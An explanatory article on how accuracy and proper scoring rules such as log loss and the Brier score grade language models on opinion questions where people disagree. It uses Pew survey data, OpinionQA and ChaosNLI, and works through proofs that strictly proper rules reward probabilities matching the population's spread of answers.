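# How accuracy and proper scoring rules reward different answers when people disagree

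## What is being scored when people disagree about the answer?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a prediction and its outcome into a number. Researchers use scoring rules, along with plain accuracy, to grade language models, which are programs that assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Grading is easy when everyone accepts one answer, as with the capital of Italy. When people disagree, as they do on questions of opinion, value or judgement, different scores reward different answers. Accuracy against the most common answer is highest for a model that always gives that answer. Log loss and the Brier score, two standard scoring rules for probabilities, are best on average for a model whose probabilities equal the shares of people giving each answer.

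### A question that divides Americans

In April 2017, Pew Research Center (2017) asked American adults how much they thought easy legal access to guns contributed to gun violence in the United States. 30% said "a great deal", 29% "a fair amount", 27% "not too much" and 13% "not at all", while less than 0.5% gave no answer. The most popular answer led the next by one point, which is within the poll's margin of error, and about 70% of respondents did not choose it.

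The same question appears in OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics from guns and privacy to race, gender and trust in science. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people recruited from randomly chosen US addresses and surveyed repeatedly. Polls suited the purpose because experts write the questions, the multiple-choice format is easy to use in a model's prompt, and Pew keeps each person's answers together with details such as age, party and religion. With these details, Santurkar and colleagues could work out the answers of 60 groups as well as those of the whole US public. The dataset is in English and covers only the United States.

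OpinionQA's shares for the gun question may differ slightly from Pew's published ones, because Pew used only the 3,930 people who answered both the poll with that question and one the month before, whereas OpinionQA lists 4,168 responses.

### Population, respondent and model

Three symbols keep the comparison straight.

The **population distribution**, *p*, is the share of a stated group of people who give each answer to a question. For the gun question and US adults, *p* is roughly (0.30, 0.29, 0.27, 0.13), which sums to 0.99 because of rounding. Santurkar and colleagues computed such shares with Pew's survey weights, which count some respondents more than others to correct for differences between the sample and the population. They excluded refusals from these shares and compared them separately.

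The value of *p* depends on which group is stated. Axios, in *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017), reported from the same poll that 43% of Democrats but 15% of Republicans thought legal access contributed a great deal to gun violence. Pew Research Center also found gun owners and non-owners much further apart on legal access than on illegal access. The same question therefore has one *p* for US adults, another for Republicans and another for gun owners, and a model close to one of these can be far from the others.

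One respondent's answer is *y*. It is a single option, such as "a fair amount", and carries no information about how anyone else replied.

The **model distribution**, *q*, is the probability the model gives each answer. To measure it, Santurkar and colleagues showed the model a question with lettered options and recorded the logarithm of the probability that the next piece of text would be "A", "B" and so on. In their example, they prompted text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, to answer as a Democrat would. For the gun question, the logarithms were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Converting these to probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.55 and 0.45 for the first two options, and less than two in a million for each of the others. Researchers can also measure *q* in other ways, such as drawing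 many answers or asking the model for percentages, and these methods can give different results.

The **modal answer** is the answer that more people give than any other. For the gun question it is "a great deal", which 30% of people gave. Papers often call the modal answer "the majority label" even when, as here, fewer than half of people give it.

### One label or the whole distribution

A researcher who wants to grade *q* has to choose what to grade it against. The traditional choice in machine learning is a single "gold" label, usually the most common answer among a handful of people paid to label the example. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepted this practice for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but objected to it for questions like whether a comment is toxic. Some of the variation in answers to such questions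 is error, but much of it comes from ambiguity or real differences of view, and a single label discards all of it.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, measured how much disagreement a single label can hide. In the main task they studied, people read a passage and judge whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 existing examples where the winning answer had received only three of the original five votes. One passage describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The gold label was "definitely correct", but the 100 new labels split 50–50 between "definitely correct" and "neither".

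The new labels changed the modal answer for about a quarter of the examples from one source and nearly a third from the other. For a woman on a bench wearing headphones, three of the original five labellers had judged it definitely correct that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new labellers chose "neither". The examples were chosen because they were close calls, so these rates overstate how often the modal answer of five people would differ from that of a hundred on an ordinary example. Still, the changes show that a gold label is an estimate, from a small sample, of what most people would say.

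The choice of reference can also change which model scores best. Nie and colleagues tested nine language models of the time on the examples from the second source. RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy against the new modal answers, 64%, and DistilBERT, a compressed model, had the lowest, 51%. But DistilBERT came closest of the nine to the distribution of human labels, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower is closer (0.67, against 0.87 for RoBERTa-large). A baseline that gave all three options equal probability scored 0.36, better than every model, so DistilBERT may have come closest through hedging alone, and its score doesn't show that it understood the disagreement better.

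Whole-population references have since become common in work on opinion polls. For example, *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) studies how well models reproduce the distribution of Americans' answers to political questions.

### One answer or a set of probabilities

Researchers also make a separate choice about what to take from the model. They can take one answer, either the option with the highest probability or one drawn at random according to *q*, or they can take all of *q*. Taking only the top option discards the probabilities, so a model that gives that option 0.51 looks the same as one that gives it 0.99.

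The common scores combine these choices in different ways. Accuracy is the proportion of questions on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. Sampled accuracy is how often one answer drawn from the model matches the reference answer. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the answer that occurred. The Brier score codes the answer that occurred as 1 and the other options as 0, then sums the squared differences between these values and the stated probabilities. Distances compare *q* with *p* directly. Total variation distance, for instance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between them.

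| Score | Taken from the model | Reference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | one answer | one label, usually the modal answer | higher |
| Sampled accuracy | one answer drawn from *q* | one label | higher |
| Log loss | all of *q* | one answer, *y* | lower |
| Brier score | all of *q* | one answer, *y* | lower |
| Total variation, Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances | all of *q* | all of *p* | lower |
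| OpinionQA's alignment score | all of *q* | all of *p* | higher (1 is an exact match) |

Whether higher or lower scores are better is a convention. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), an influential treatment by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery counts higher scores as better, while most recent work counts lower scores as better. Multiplying a score by minus one switches between the two conventions and changes nothing else. Log loss and the Brier score, as defined above, are penalties, so lower is better.

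### Expected score

Log loss and the Brier score compare *q* with one person's answer, which may seem an odd way to grade a model on a divided population. The link is the expected score, the average score over respondents drawn at random from the population. Write S(*q*, *y*) for the score that the report *q* earns when the respondent answers *y*. With options A, B and C, the expected score is

p(A) × S(*q*, A) + p(B) × S(*q*, B) + p(C) × S(*q*, C).

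Suppose a scoring formula gives a report 2 points if the respondent says A, 1 point for B and none for C. If 55% of people say A, 30% say B and 15% say C, the expected score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 0, or 1.40. If people were split equally among the three answers, the same report would average 1.00 under the same formula.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution from which the observation really comes. For a weather forecaster, the observation is whether it rains tomorrow. The definition also applies to survey questions, where the observation is the answer of whichever person the pollster happens to reach. That answer is uncertain because we don't know who the person will be, even if each respondent is sure of her own view.

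Averaging over respondents reflects their disagreement only if their separate answers are kept. If a researcher first reduces the answers to the most common label and then computes log loss against that label, every *y* in the calculation is the same, so log loss scores the predicted probabilities as if everyone agreed.

### Four reports on one divided question

Consider a question with three options on which the population distribution is *p* = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). Here the modal answer, A, does have a majority, although 45% of people reject it. Four models answer the question with these probabilities:

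| Report | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| Over-concentrated | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The last column describes **spread**, meaning how the answers divide among the options. Entropy measures spread as the negative sum of each probability times its logarithm. With natural logarithms, it ranges from zero when everyone agrees to a maximum of 1.10 for three options or 1.39 for four. The gun question has four options and an entropy of about 1.34, so its answers are close to evenly split. Entropy is not a score, because it involves only one distribution. A report could have the same entropy as *p* and still put the largest share on the wrong option.

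**Opinion collapse** is a model putting all or nearly all its probability on one answer when people are divided. The collapsed report fits this definition fully. The over-concentrated report ranks the options correctly and keeps some probability on each, but it exaggerates A's lead and cuts B and C to half their actual shares or less. Text-davinci-003's answer to the gun question when responding as a Democrat is a mixed case, because it split most of its probability almost evenly between two options and gave almost none to the other two. A low-entropy answer is not always a collapse. If 95% of people give the same answer, a model that puts 0.95 on it is reporting their opinions accurately.

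**Calibrated spread** means that the model's probabilities equal the shares of people giving each answer, as in the matched report. In forecasting and machine learning, "calibrated" usually describes a forecaster who is right about 70% of the time when she says 70%, which requires an outcome that settles who was right. Where people disagree, researchers have sometimes treated the majority's answer as the truth, and Plank reported that she and colleagues had found this practice faulty in theory and in experiments. In calibrated spread, a probability of 0.55 on A means that 55% of the population says A. It doesn't imply that A is 55% likely to be true or that A is the better view. A model can have perfectly calibrated spread on a question where most people are mistaken, or, in an example that Santurkar and colleagues raised, where the group it matches holds racist views.

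## Why does accuracy favour always giving the most common answer?

When people disagree on a question, researchers who report accuracy may have checked whether the model's top option is the most common answer, whether an answer drawn from the model's distribution *q* is the most common answer, or whether a drawn answer matches that of a randomly chosen respondent. Putting all probability on the most common answer gets the best possible score on all three measures, though on the first, any other distribution with the same top option scores equally well.

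### Three ways to compute accuracy

Suppose again that 55% of people say A, 30% say B and 15% say C. Top-answer accuracy is 1 for the collapsed, matched and over-concentrated reports, because all three give A the highest probability. A report as evenly spread as (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) would also score 1. The uniform report has no single top option, so it scores 1/3 on average if the researcher breaks the tie at random.

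Gneiting and Raftery classify the closely related zero-one score, which rewards a forecast when its most probable option occurs, as proper but not strictly proper. If respondents are drawn at random, the matched and collapsed reports both score 0.55 on average. A forecaster who believes *p* can do no better than report *p*, but any other report with A as the most probable option scores just as well on average.

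Sampled accuracy against the modal answer is stricter. The drawn answer is A with probability *q*(A), so the expected score is *q*(A), which is highest only when *q*(A) = 1. A model that reproduced the population's distribution of answers exactly would be marked wrong 45% of the time.

It may seem that comparing the drawn answer with a random respondent's answer would fix this, because the calculation then uses everyone's answers instead of only the most common one. The two agree on A with probability *p*(A)*q*(A), on B with probability *p*(B)*q*(B), and so on, which makes the expected score

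*p*(A)*q*(A) + *p*(B)*q*(B) + *p*(C)*q*(C).

For the over-concentrated report this is 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.4925.

| Report | Top option against modal answer | Drawn answer against modal answer | Drawn answer against random respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Over-concentrated | 1 | 0.80 | 0.4925 |
| Matched | 1 | 0.55 | 0.415 |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |

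Always answering A gives the highest expected accuracy. Expected accuracy is the sum, over all options, of *q*, the probability of giving that answer, times *p*, the share of people who agree with it. No option has a larger share than A, so replacing every *p* in the sum with *p*(A) can never lower it. Because the *q*s add up to 1, the sum then equals *p*(A), or 0.55. A report reaches this maximum only if it puts no probability on any option less popular than A. The matched model falls short because it says B 30% of the time, and only 30% of people agree with B, compared with 55% for A.

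The accuracy gained by always giving the most common answer, instead of drawing answers in proportion to their popularity, depends on how people divide. On the gun question, always answering "a great deal" would match about 30% of respondents, while proportional drawing would match about 27%. With two options, the gain is largest at a 75–25 split, where the most common answer matches 75% of people and proportional drawing matches 62.5%. There is no gain when everyone agrees or when people split evenly.

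Statisticians call this third version the linear score, because the reward is just the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery use a continuous example to show that it is improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that a quantity follows the standard bell curve. She gets a better expected score by stating a flat distribution over a narrow range around zero than by stating her actual belief, even though the flat distribution rules out values she thinks quite likely. This works for any range that extends less than about 0.83 on either side of zero.

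### Why a mixture of answers never does better

The result holds for any way of marking answers one at a time. Let *s*(*a*, *y*) be the marks for giving answer *a* when the respondent says *y*, and let *g*(*a*) be the average of those marks over the whole population. A model that draws its answer from *q* has the expected score

*q*(A)*g*(A) + *q*(B)*g*(B) + *q*(C)*g*(C).

This is a weighted average of the three *g* values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Always giving the answer with the largest *g* therefore does at least as well as any mixture. A mixture ties only if every answer it uses has the largest *g*.

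Expected accuracy is linear in *q*, the probabilities assigned to the answers. Moving a tenth of the probability from B to A changes the score by the same amount whether A started with 0.2 or 0.8. If A is more common than B, every such move raises the score, so putting all the probability on the most common answer gives the best score. If two answers tie for most common, any split between them does equally well, but accuracy doesn't specifically reward matching *q* to the proportion of people who give each answer.

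Even when near misses earn partial credit, a model scores best by repeating a single answer, though it may not be the most common one. Suppose a researcher gives full marks for agreeing with a respondent on the gun question and half marks for being one step away on the four-point scale. The average mark is then about 0.45 for always saying "a great deal", 0.58 for "a fair amount", 0.48 for "not too much" and 0.27 for "not at all". The best policy is always to say "a fair amount", even though it isn't the most common answer.

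The argument works only if the researcher marks each drawn answer separately. If she draws a hundred answers and compares how often each answer appears with its share in the population, the score depends on all the answers together and may not be linear in *q*.

### Mode, median or mean

The best single answer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, usually called the loss. Suppose the options on the gun question are numbered from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"). Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the right one, the best answer is the mode, option 1. Under absolute error, which is the number of steps between the answer and the respondent's choice, it is the median, option 2. Under squared error it is the mean, about 2.23, which is not one of the options, so a model that has to pick an option should pick 2, the closest. The mean and the choice of 2 as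 the closest option both depend on the researcher's decision to treat the four options as equally spaced.

A model also raises its expected squared error by spreading its answers. If it draws an answer from *q*, its expected squared error is that of always giving *q*'s mean, plus the variance of *q*. On the gun question, always answering 2.23 has an expected squared error of about 1.05. Drawing answers in the same proportions as the population gives exactly twice that, about 2.09. Gneiting and Raftery note that the predictive model choice criterion, a measure for comparing statistical models that was then attracting attention, adds up these same two terms. A forecaster therefore gets the best score on it by stating a single number, even if she believes in a wide distribution.

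Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that when the loss isn't fixed beforehand, different losses can favour different forecasters. He simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true mean each day, the optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error (5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist). But the pessimist narrowly had the lowest absolute error (0.96, against 0.97 for the statistician), and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the error by the forecast. When Gneiting let the statistician choose the best forecast for each loss, her absolute error fell to 0.86 and her relative error to 0.75, and she beat both of the others. He recommends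 either telling forecasters the loss in advance or asking them for a named quantity, such as the mean, and then using a loss for which that quantity is the best forecast.

### Accuracy is nearly the only score that picks out the mode

The mean is the best answer under many losses, and the median is the best under many others. But Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proved that when the options are separate, the mode is always the best answer only under zero-one loss.

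Accuracy always favours the most common answer because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a moderator must decide whether to remove a comment, and readers disagree about whether it is toxic. Let *c* be the penalty for removing it when a randomly chosen reader finds it harmless, and 2 − *c* the penalty for leaving it up when that reader finds it toxic. Removal is the better choice when the share of readers who find it toxic is at least *c*/2. The more common view wins every time only if this threshold is one half, which means *c* = 1 and the two mistakes are equally bad. If leaving up a toxic comment is three times as bad as removing a harmless one, *c* is 0.5 and the threshold is 25%. The moderator should then remove a comment that only 30% of readers find toxic.

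Gneiting extended the argument to longer lists of options by applying it to subsets of them. He assumed that a right answer never receives a larger penalty than a wrong one, and he ignored changes to the penalties that cannot affect the choice, such as doubling them all. He also quoted the statistician David Hand's view that zero-one loss "is rarely what users of classification methods really want".

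A loss is strictly consistent for a quantity if reporting that quantity is the only way to get the best expected score, whatever the true distribution. A quantity is elicitable if such a loss exists. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, describe zero-one loss as essentially the only strictly consistent loss for the mode when answers come from a discrete list. They prove that when answers can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, no loss is strictly consistent for the mode, even for smooth distributions with one peak.

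The proof starts from a distribution that is flat over some interval. Two curves with tiny bumps at different points in the interval have different modes, but both can be as close as you like to the flat one. As the bumps shrink, the expected loss of any given report approaches the same value under both curves. Each mode must be the best report for its own curve, so in the limit both modes must have the same average loss over the interval. Repeating this for every interval shows that the loss barely depends on the report, so minimising it can't identify the mode.

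A researcher can't get around this by asking for other quantities and computing the mode from them, at least with quantities of the usual kinds. This method works for the variance, which is not elicitable by itself but can be computed from the mean and the mean of the squares, which are. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that under a fairly weak technical condition, the mode can't be computed from any finite set of the usual elicitable quantities.

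For questions with numerical answers, such as what a fair minimum wage would be, the "most common answer" can depend on how close an answer must be to count as correct. If a researcher accepts any answer within a dollar of the respondent's figure, the answer most likely to be marked correct is the middle of the two-dollar range that contains the most respondents. A different tolerance can move that range. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because their writers have already fixed the options.

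### What the majority label throws away

If 51% of people say yes to one question and 99% say yes to another, both questions are labelled "yes" in the test set. A model that answers yes to both has perfect accuracy, although 49% of people disagree with it on the first question and only 1% on the second.

Real test items differ just as much. In one item from Nie and colleagues' ChaosNLI dataset, a man running a marathon is talking to his friend, and all 100 people judged the statement that a man is running "definitely correct". In another, an elderly woman is crafting a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. For that item, 35 people chose "definitely correct", 31 "neither" and 34 "definitely incorrect". The most common answer to both items is "definitely correct".

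The label can also change when *p* hardly does. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives a question from a dataset based on the game show *Family Feud*. Of 100 people, 49 answered "magazines", 43 "newspapers", 4 "road signs" and 2 "billboards". If four of the people who said "magazines" had said "newspapers" instead, "newspapers" would have become the most common answer. The accuracy of a model that always said "magazines" would have dropped from 1 to 0 against the label, but its agreement with respondents would have dropped only from 49% to 45%. Even if the original shares were exactly right for the whole population, "newspapers" would come out ahead in about a quarter of new samples of 100 people.

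The same instability appears when the answers come from a model. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a training method that rewards a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own samples. When there are few samples and the answers are evenly divided, the most common answer can change at random.

Majority labels are still in common use. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests a panel of nine language models on ChaosNLI, mainly by measuring whether they match the label most people chose. As a check, it also compares the distribution of the panel's nine votes with that of the 100 human labels. The total variation distance between them was 0.192 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.345 on the third where they disagreed most. According to the paper, the larger distance is consistent with models making the same errors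 and choosing the same option. Having only nine votes would explain part of the 0.345 but not all of it, since nine independent draws from a population split evenly three ways would differ from the true shares by about 0.18 on average.

### Calibration against the majority

Calibration error takes into account a model's probabilities as well as its top answer, but it normally still counts an answer as right only if it matches the majority label. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by the probability the model gave its top option. It compares each group's average probability with the proportion of top options that were right, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

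Suppose that on every item in a test, 60% of people give one answer and 40% give the other. A matched model puts 0.6 on the more common answer each time. That answer is always the majority label, so the model's accuracy is 1 and its calibration error is 0.4. A collapsed model puts 1 on the more common answer, so its accuracy is also 1 and its calibration error is zero. By this measure the matched model is badly underconfident and the collapsed model is perfect, even though only the matched model reflects how people are divided.

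Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested this on about 1,500 ChaosNLI examples, each with 100 human labels. They compared a RoBERTa model they had trained on the same task with an "oracle" that reported the shares of the human labels. They also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities more even. They chose 2.0 using the test data itself, to see the best the method could do.

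| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation distance from human shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle had the worst calibration error of the three, although its probabilities exactly matched the shares of people who chose each answer. Its accuracy is 1, so its error of 0.25 is the gap between 1 and its average confidence. The most common answer therefore had about 75% of the labels on average. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error by more than three quarters but barely moved its probabilities towards the human ones. It improved the worst predictions but made some that had been almost exactly right worse.

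To judge how much room for improvement was left, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and treated the share that each answer received as the prediction of a very good model. Two such sets of human votes had almost identical patterns of error, and RoBERTa's pattern was far from theirs, both before and after scaling. Baan and colleagues note that each set of 100 labels may mix groups with different views, in which case the overall shares may not describe any of those groups.

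This measure rewards collapse only if the model already picks the most common answer. RoBERTa did so on 74% of the items, so putting a probability of 1 on its top option every time would have raised its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.26. It could also have got a low error by putting 0.74 on its top option for every item, whether or not people agreed about that item. The measure rewards confidence that equals the rate of agreement with the majority, so the best confidence rises towards 1, or full collapse, as the model gets better at predicting the majority.

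A newer experiment found the same conflict between measures in trained models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained copies of DeBERTa, another language model, on 2,179 ChaosNLI examples. Some copies learned from the majority label and others from the full shares of the 100 labels. On 467 new examples, the results averaged over five training runs were:

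| | Trained on majority label | Trained on full shares | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.769 | 0.778 | higher |
| Expected calibration error against the majority | 0.036 | 0.098 | lower |
| Squared difference from human shares | 0.118 | 0.079 | lower |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from human shares | 0.226 | 0.136 | lower |

The difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The model trained on the majority label had lower calibration error, but the model trained on the full shares was closer to the human shares on both Kullback–Leibler divergence and squared difference. The Kullback–Leibler result is partly expected, because that model was trained to minimise the same quantity. Neither model was trained to minimise the squared difference. Kohli also trained on the labels of 80 people, tested against those of the other 20, and reached the same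 conclusions.

### When the model has to give one answer

Accuracy can be defended on the grounds that many uses of a model call for one answer. A moderator must keep a comment or remove it, and Gneiting (2010) lists decisions, reporting requirements and tradition among the reasons people still ask for single forecasts. If all mistakes are equally bad, the most common answer is the best one to give, and accuracy correctly ranks models by how often they give it.

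This is a good argument for choosing the top option, but not for a collapsed *q*. A matched model can state its probabilities and let the moderator pick the largest, which gives the same top-answer accuracy as the collapsed model. The matched model is less accurate only if it has to answer by drawing at random from *q*, and a moderator who needs one decision has no reason to require that.

Probabilities become necessary when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a model gives a probability of 0.30 for the comment that 30% of readers find toxic, a moderator who considers the two mistakes equally bad can leave it up, and a moderator with a threshold of 25% can take it down. If a model always answers "not toxic" and gives a probability of zero, both moderators would leave the comment up. The two models would score the same on accuracy against the majority label. Because the most common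 answer can be a poor choice when mistakes are not equally bad, Gneiting suggested in the 2017 note that practitioners work with models that give probabilities instead of only labels.

For questions with two options, a 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, shows more exactly how narrow accuracy is. Under the theorem, a proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event amounts to a set of weights on different decisions, which vary in how bad one mistake is relative to the other. Accuracy puts all its weight on the decision in which both mistakes are equally bad. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over all these decisions, so a model does well on it only if its probabilities are useful to moderators with all sorts of thresholds.

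## Why do log loss and the Brier score favour matching the spread?

Accuracy is linear in *q*, but log loss and the Brier score are curved, so each extra hundredth of probability on an answer helps less than the one before. The score stops improving exactly when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people giving each answer.

Under a proper scoring rule, no report gets a better expected score than *p*, the true spread of answers, whatever *p* is. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report gets a worse expected score. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, so they favour matching the spread. Top-answer accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, so other reports can score as well as *p*.

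### From rain forecasts to opinion polls

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He proposed what is now called the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. He illustrated it with ten forecasts, after three of which it rained. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would do best to give a 0.3 chance of rain every time, for a score of 0.42. Giving 0.2 every time would score 0.44, and forecasting dry weather with certainty every time would score 0.60. Brier said the result was easy to show but gave no proof. The same calculation applies to a divided population. If three of ten respondents answer "yes", the best single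 forecast for all ten is a 0.3 chance of "yes".

I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In 1956, John McCarthy described every proper scoring rule for a finite list of outcomes and gave what *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* describes as the first clear statement of propriety in its modern form. In 1971, Leonard Savage made proper scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised McCarthy's result. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended that result to outcomes of almost any kind.

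Most of this work concerned people who might distort their forecasts to earn a better score. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends strictly proper rules even when no human forecaster is involved, for example when a researcher uses a score to set a model's parameters. An improper rule would lead the researcher to parameters that give the wrong probabilities.

Opinion questions are also difficult to score because no event settles them. In *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013) point out that proper scoring rules normally assume an observable outcome, which is missing when, say, reviewers judge a manuscript. They describe an earlier scheme called peer prediction, which uses one reviewer's report to forecast another's and scores the forecast against the other reviewer's actual report. Scoring a model against survey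 respondents also treats one person's answer as the outcome.

### The proof for log loss

If the respondent answers A, log loss is −ln *q*(A). The expected log loss over the population is therefore

−*p*(A) ln *q*(A) − *p*(B) ln *q*(B) − *p*(C) ln *q*(C).

The first step is to rewrite each term so that *p* and *q* come apart. Since ln *q*(A) equals ln *p*(A) minus ln(*p*(A)/*q*(A)), the term for A becomes

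−*p*(A) ln *p*(A) + *p*(A) ln(*p*(A)/*q*(A)).

Doing the same for B and C and collecting terms gives

expected log loss = entropy of *p* + [*p*(A) ln(*p*(A)/*q*(A)) + *p*(B) ln(*p*(B)/*q*(B)) + *p*(C) ln(*p*(C)/*q*(C))].

The entropy doesn't contain *q*, so no model can change it. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p* to *q*, which Nie and colleagues used to compare models with human labels. The remaining step is to show that the bracket is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

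For any positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, because the straight line *x* − 1 touches the logarithm curve at *x* = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. Put *x* = *q*(A)/*p*(A) and multiply both sides by *p*(A):

*p*(A) ln(*q*(A)/*p*(A)) ≤ *q*(A) − *p*(A).

Adding up the inequalities for all the options gives zero on the right, because the *q*s and the *p*s each add up to 1. The left side is the divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if *x* was 1 for every option, which means *q* = *p*. Options that nobody chooses drop out of the loss, but the argument still works because the remaining *q*s add up to at most 1.

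The over-concentrated report gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), while the population is split (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). Adding a little probability to an option lowers the expected log loss at a rate of *p*/*q*, the option's population share divided by its reported probability. This ratio is about 0.7 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so moving 0.01 from A to C lowers the expected log loss by about 0.02. Such moves keep helping until the ratio is the same for every option. Since both sets of numbers add up to 1, that ratio has to be 1, which means the report matches the population.

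### The proof for the Brier score

If the respondent answers A, the Brier score is (1 − *q*(A))² + *q*(B)² + *q*(C)². Multiplying out the first square gives

1 − 2*q*(A) + [*q*(A)² + *q*(B)² + *q*(C)²].

The bracket is the same whatever the respondent answers, so averaging over the population affects only the middle term. Writing Σ for a sum over the options, the expected score is

1 − 2Σ*pq* + Σ*q*².

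Add Σ*p*² and take it away again. Three of the terms, Σ*p*² − 2Σ*pq* + Σ*q*², then make up the sum of the squared differences between *p* and *q*:

expected Brier score = (1 − Σ*p*²) + Σ(*p* − *q*)².

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The second part is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*.

The term Σ*pq* is the expected accuracy of an answer drawn from the report and scored against a random respondent, the measure that favours collapse. The Brier score includes this term but adds Σ*q*², a penalty for concentration that equals 1 for a collapsed report, 0.665 for the over-concentrated one and 1/3 for the uniform one. Du therefore calls the Brier score the proper linear score.

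Gneiting and Raftery give a general formula in which the correction is a separate term. It takes the average mismatch between an answer drawn from the model and a respondent's answer, then subtracts half the average mismatch between two independent draws from the model. If a mismatch counts as 2 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree, the result is the Brier score. For the over-concentrated report, the average mismatch with respondents is 1.015 and half the mismatch between its own draws is 0.335, which leaves 0.680. A collapsed model always gives the same answer, so nothing is subtracted and its score is 0.900.

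### The floor under a divided question

In both proofs, part of the expected loss doesn't depend on the report. For log loss, this part is the entropy of *p*. For the Brier score, it is 1 − Σ*p*², which is also the chance that two people drawn at random give different answers. Both are zero when everyone agrees. In the running example, they are 0.975 for log loss and 0.585 for the Brier score.

| Report | Expected log loss | Above the floor | Expected Brier score | Above the floor |
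|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed (1, 0, 0) | infinite | infinite | 0.900 | 0.315 |
| Over-concentrated (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.141 | 0.167 | 0.680 | 0.095 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 0.124 | 0.667 | 0.082 |
| Matched (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0.975 | 0 | 0.585 | 0 |

The over-concentrated report ranks the options correctly but still does worse than the uniform report, which contains no information about opinion. Its log loss is 0.88 lower than the uniform report's for each respondent who answers A, but 0.80 higher for each B and 1.90 higher for each C. Because 45% of people answer B or C, its average log loss is higher. The nine models that Nie and colleagues tested on real data also did worse than a uniform baseline. A milder exaggeration, (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), does better than uniform on both scores, with an expected log loss of 0.998 and a Brier score of 0.600.

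The floor makes raw scores hard to compare across questions. On a question where people split 51 to 49, a model that matches the split exactly has an expected log loss of 0.693. On a question where they split 99 to 1, a less accurate model that puts only 0.80 on the common answer gets 0.237. The less accurate model has the lower loss because its question is easier. On the gun question, the floors are about 1.34 for log loss and 0.73 for the Brier score, while a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 gets 1.39 and 0.75. If a researcher published only the raw score, a model that matched American opinion on that question exactly would look almost worthless.

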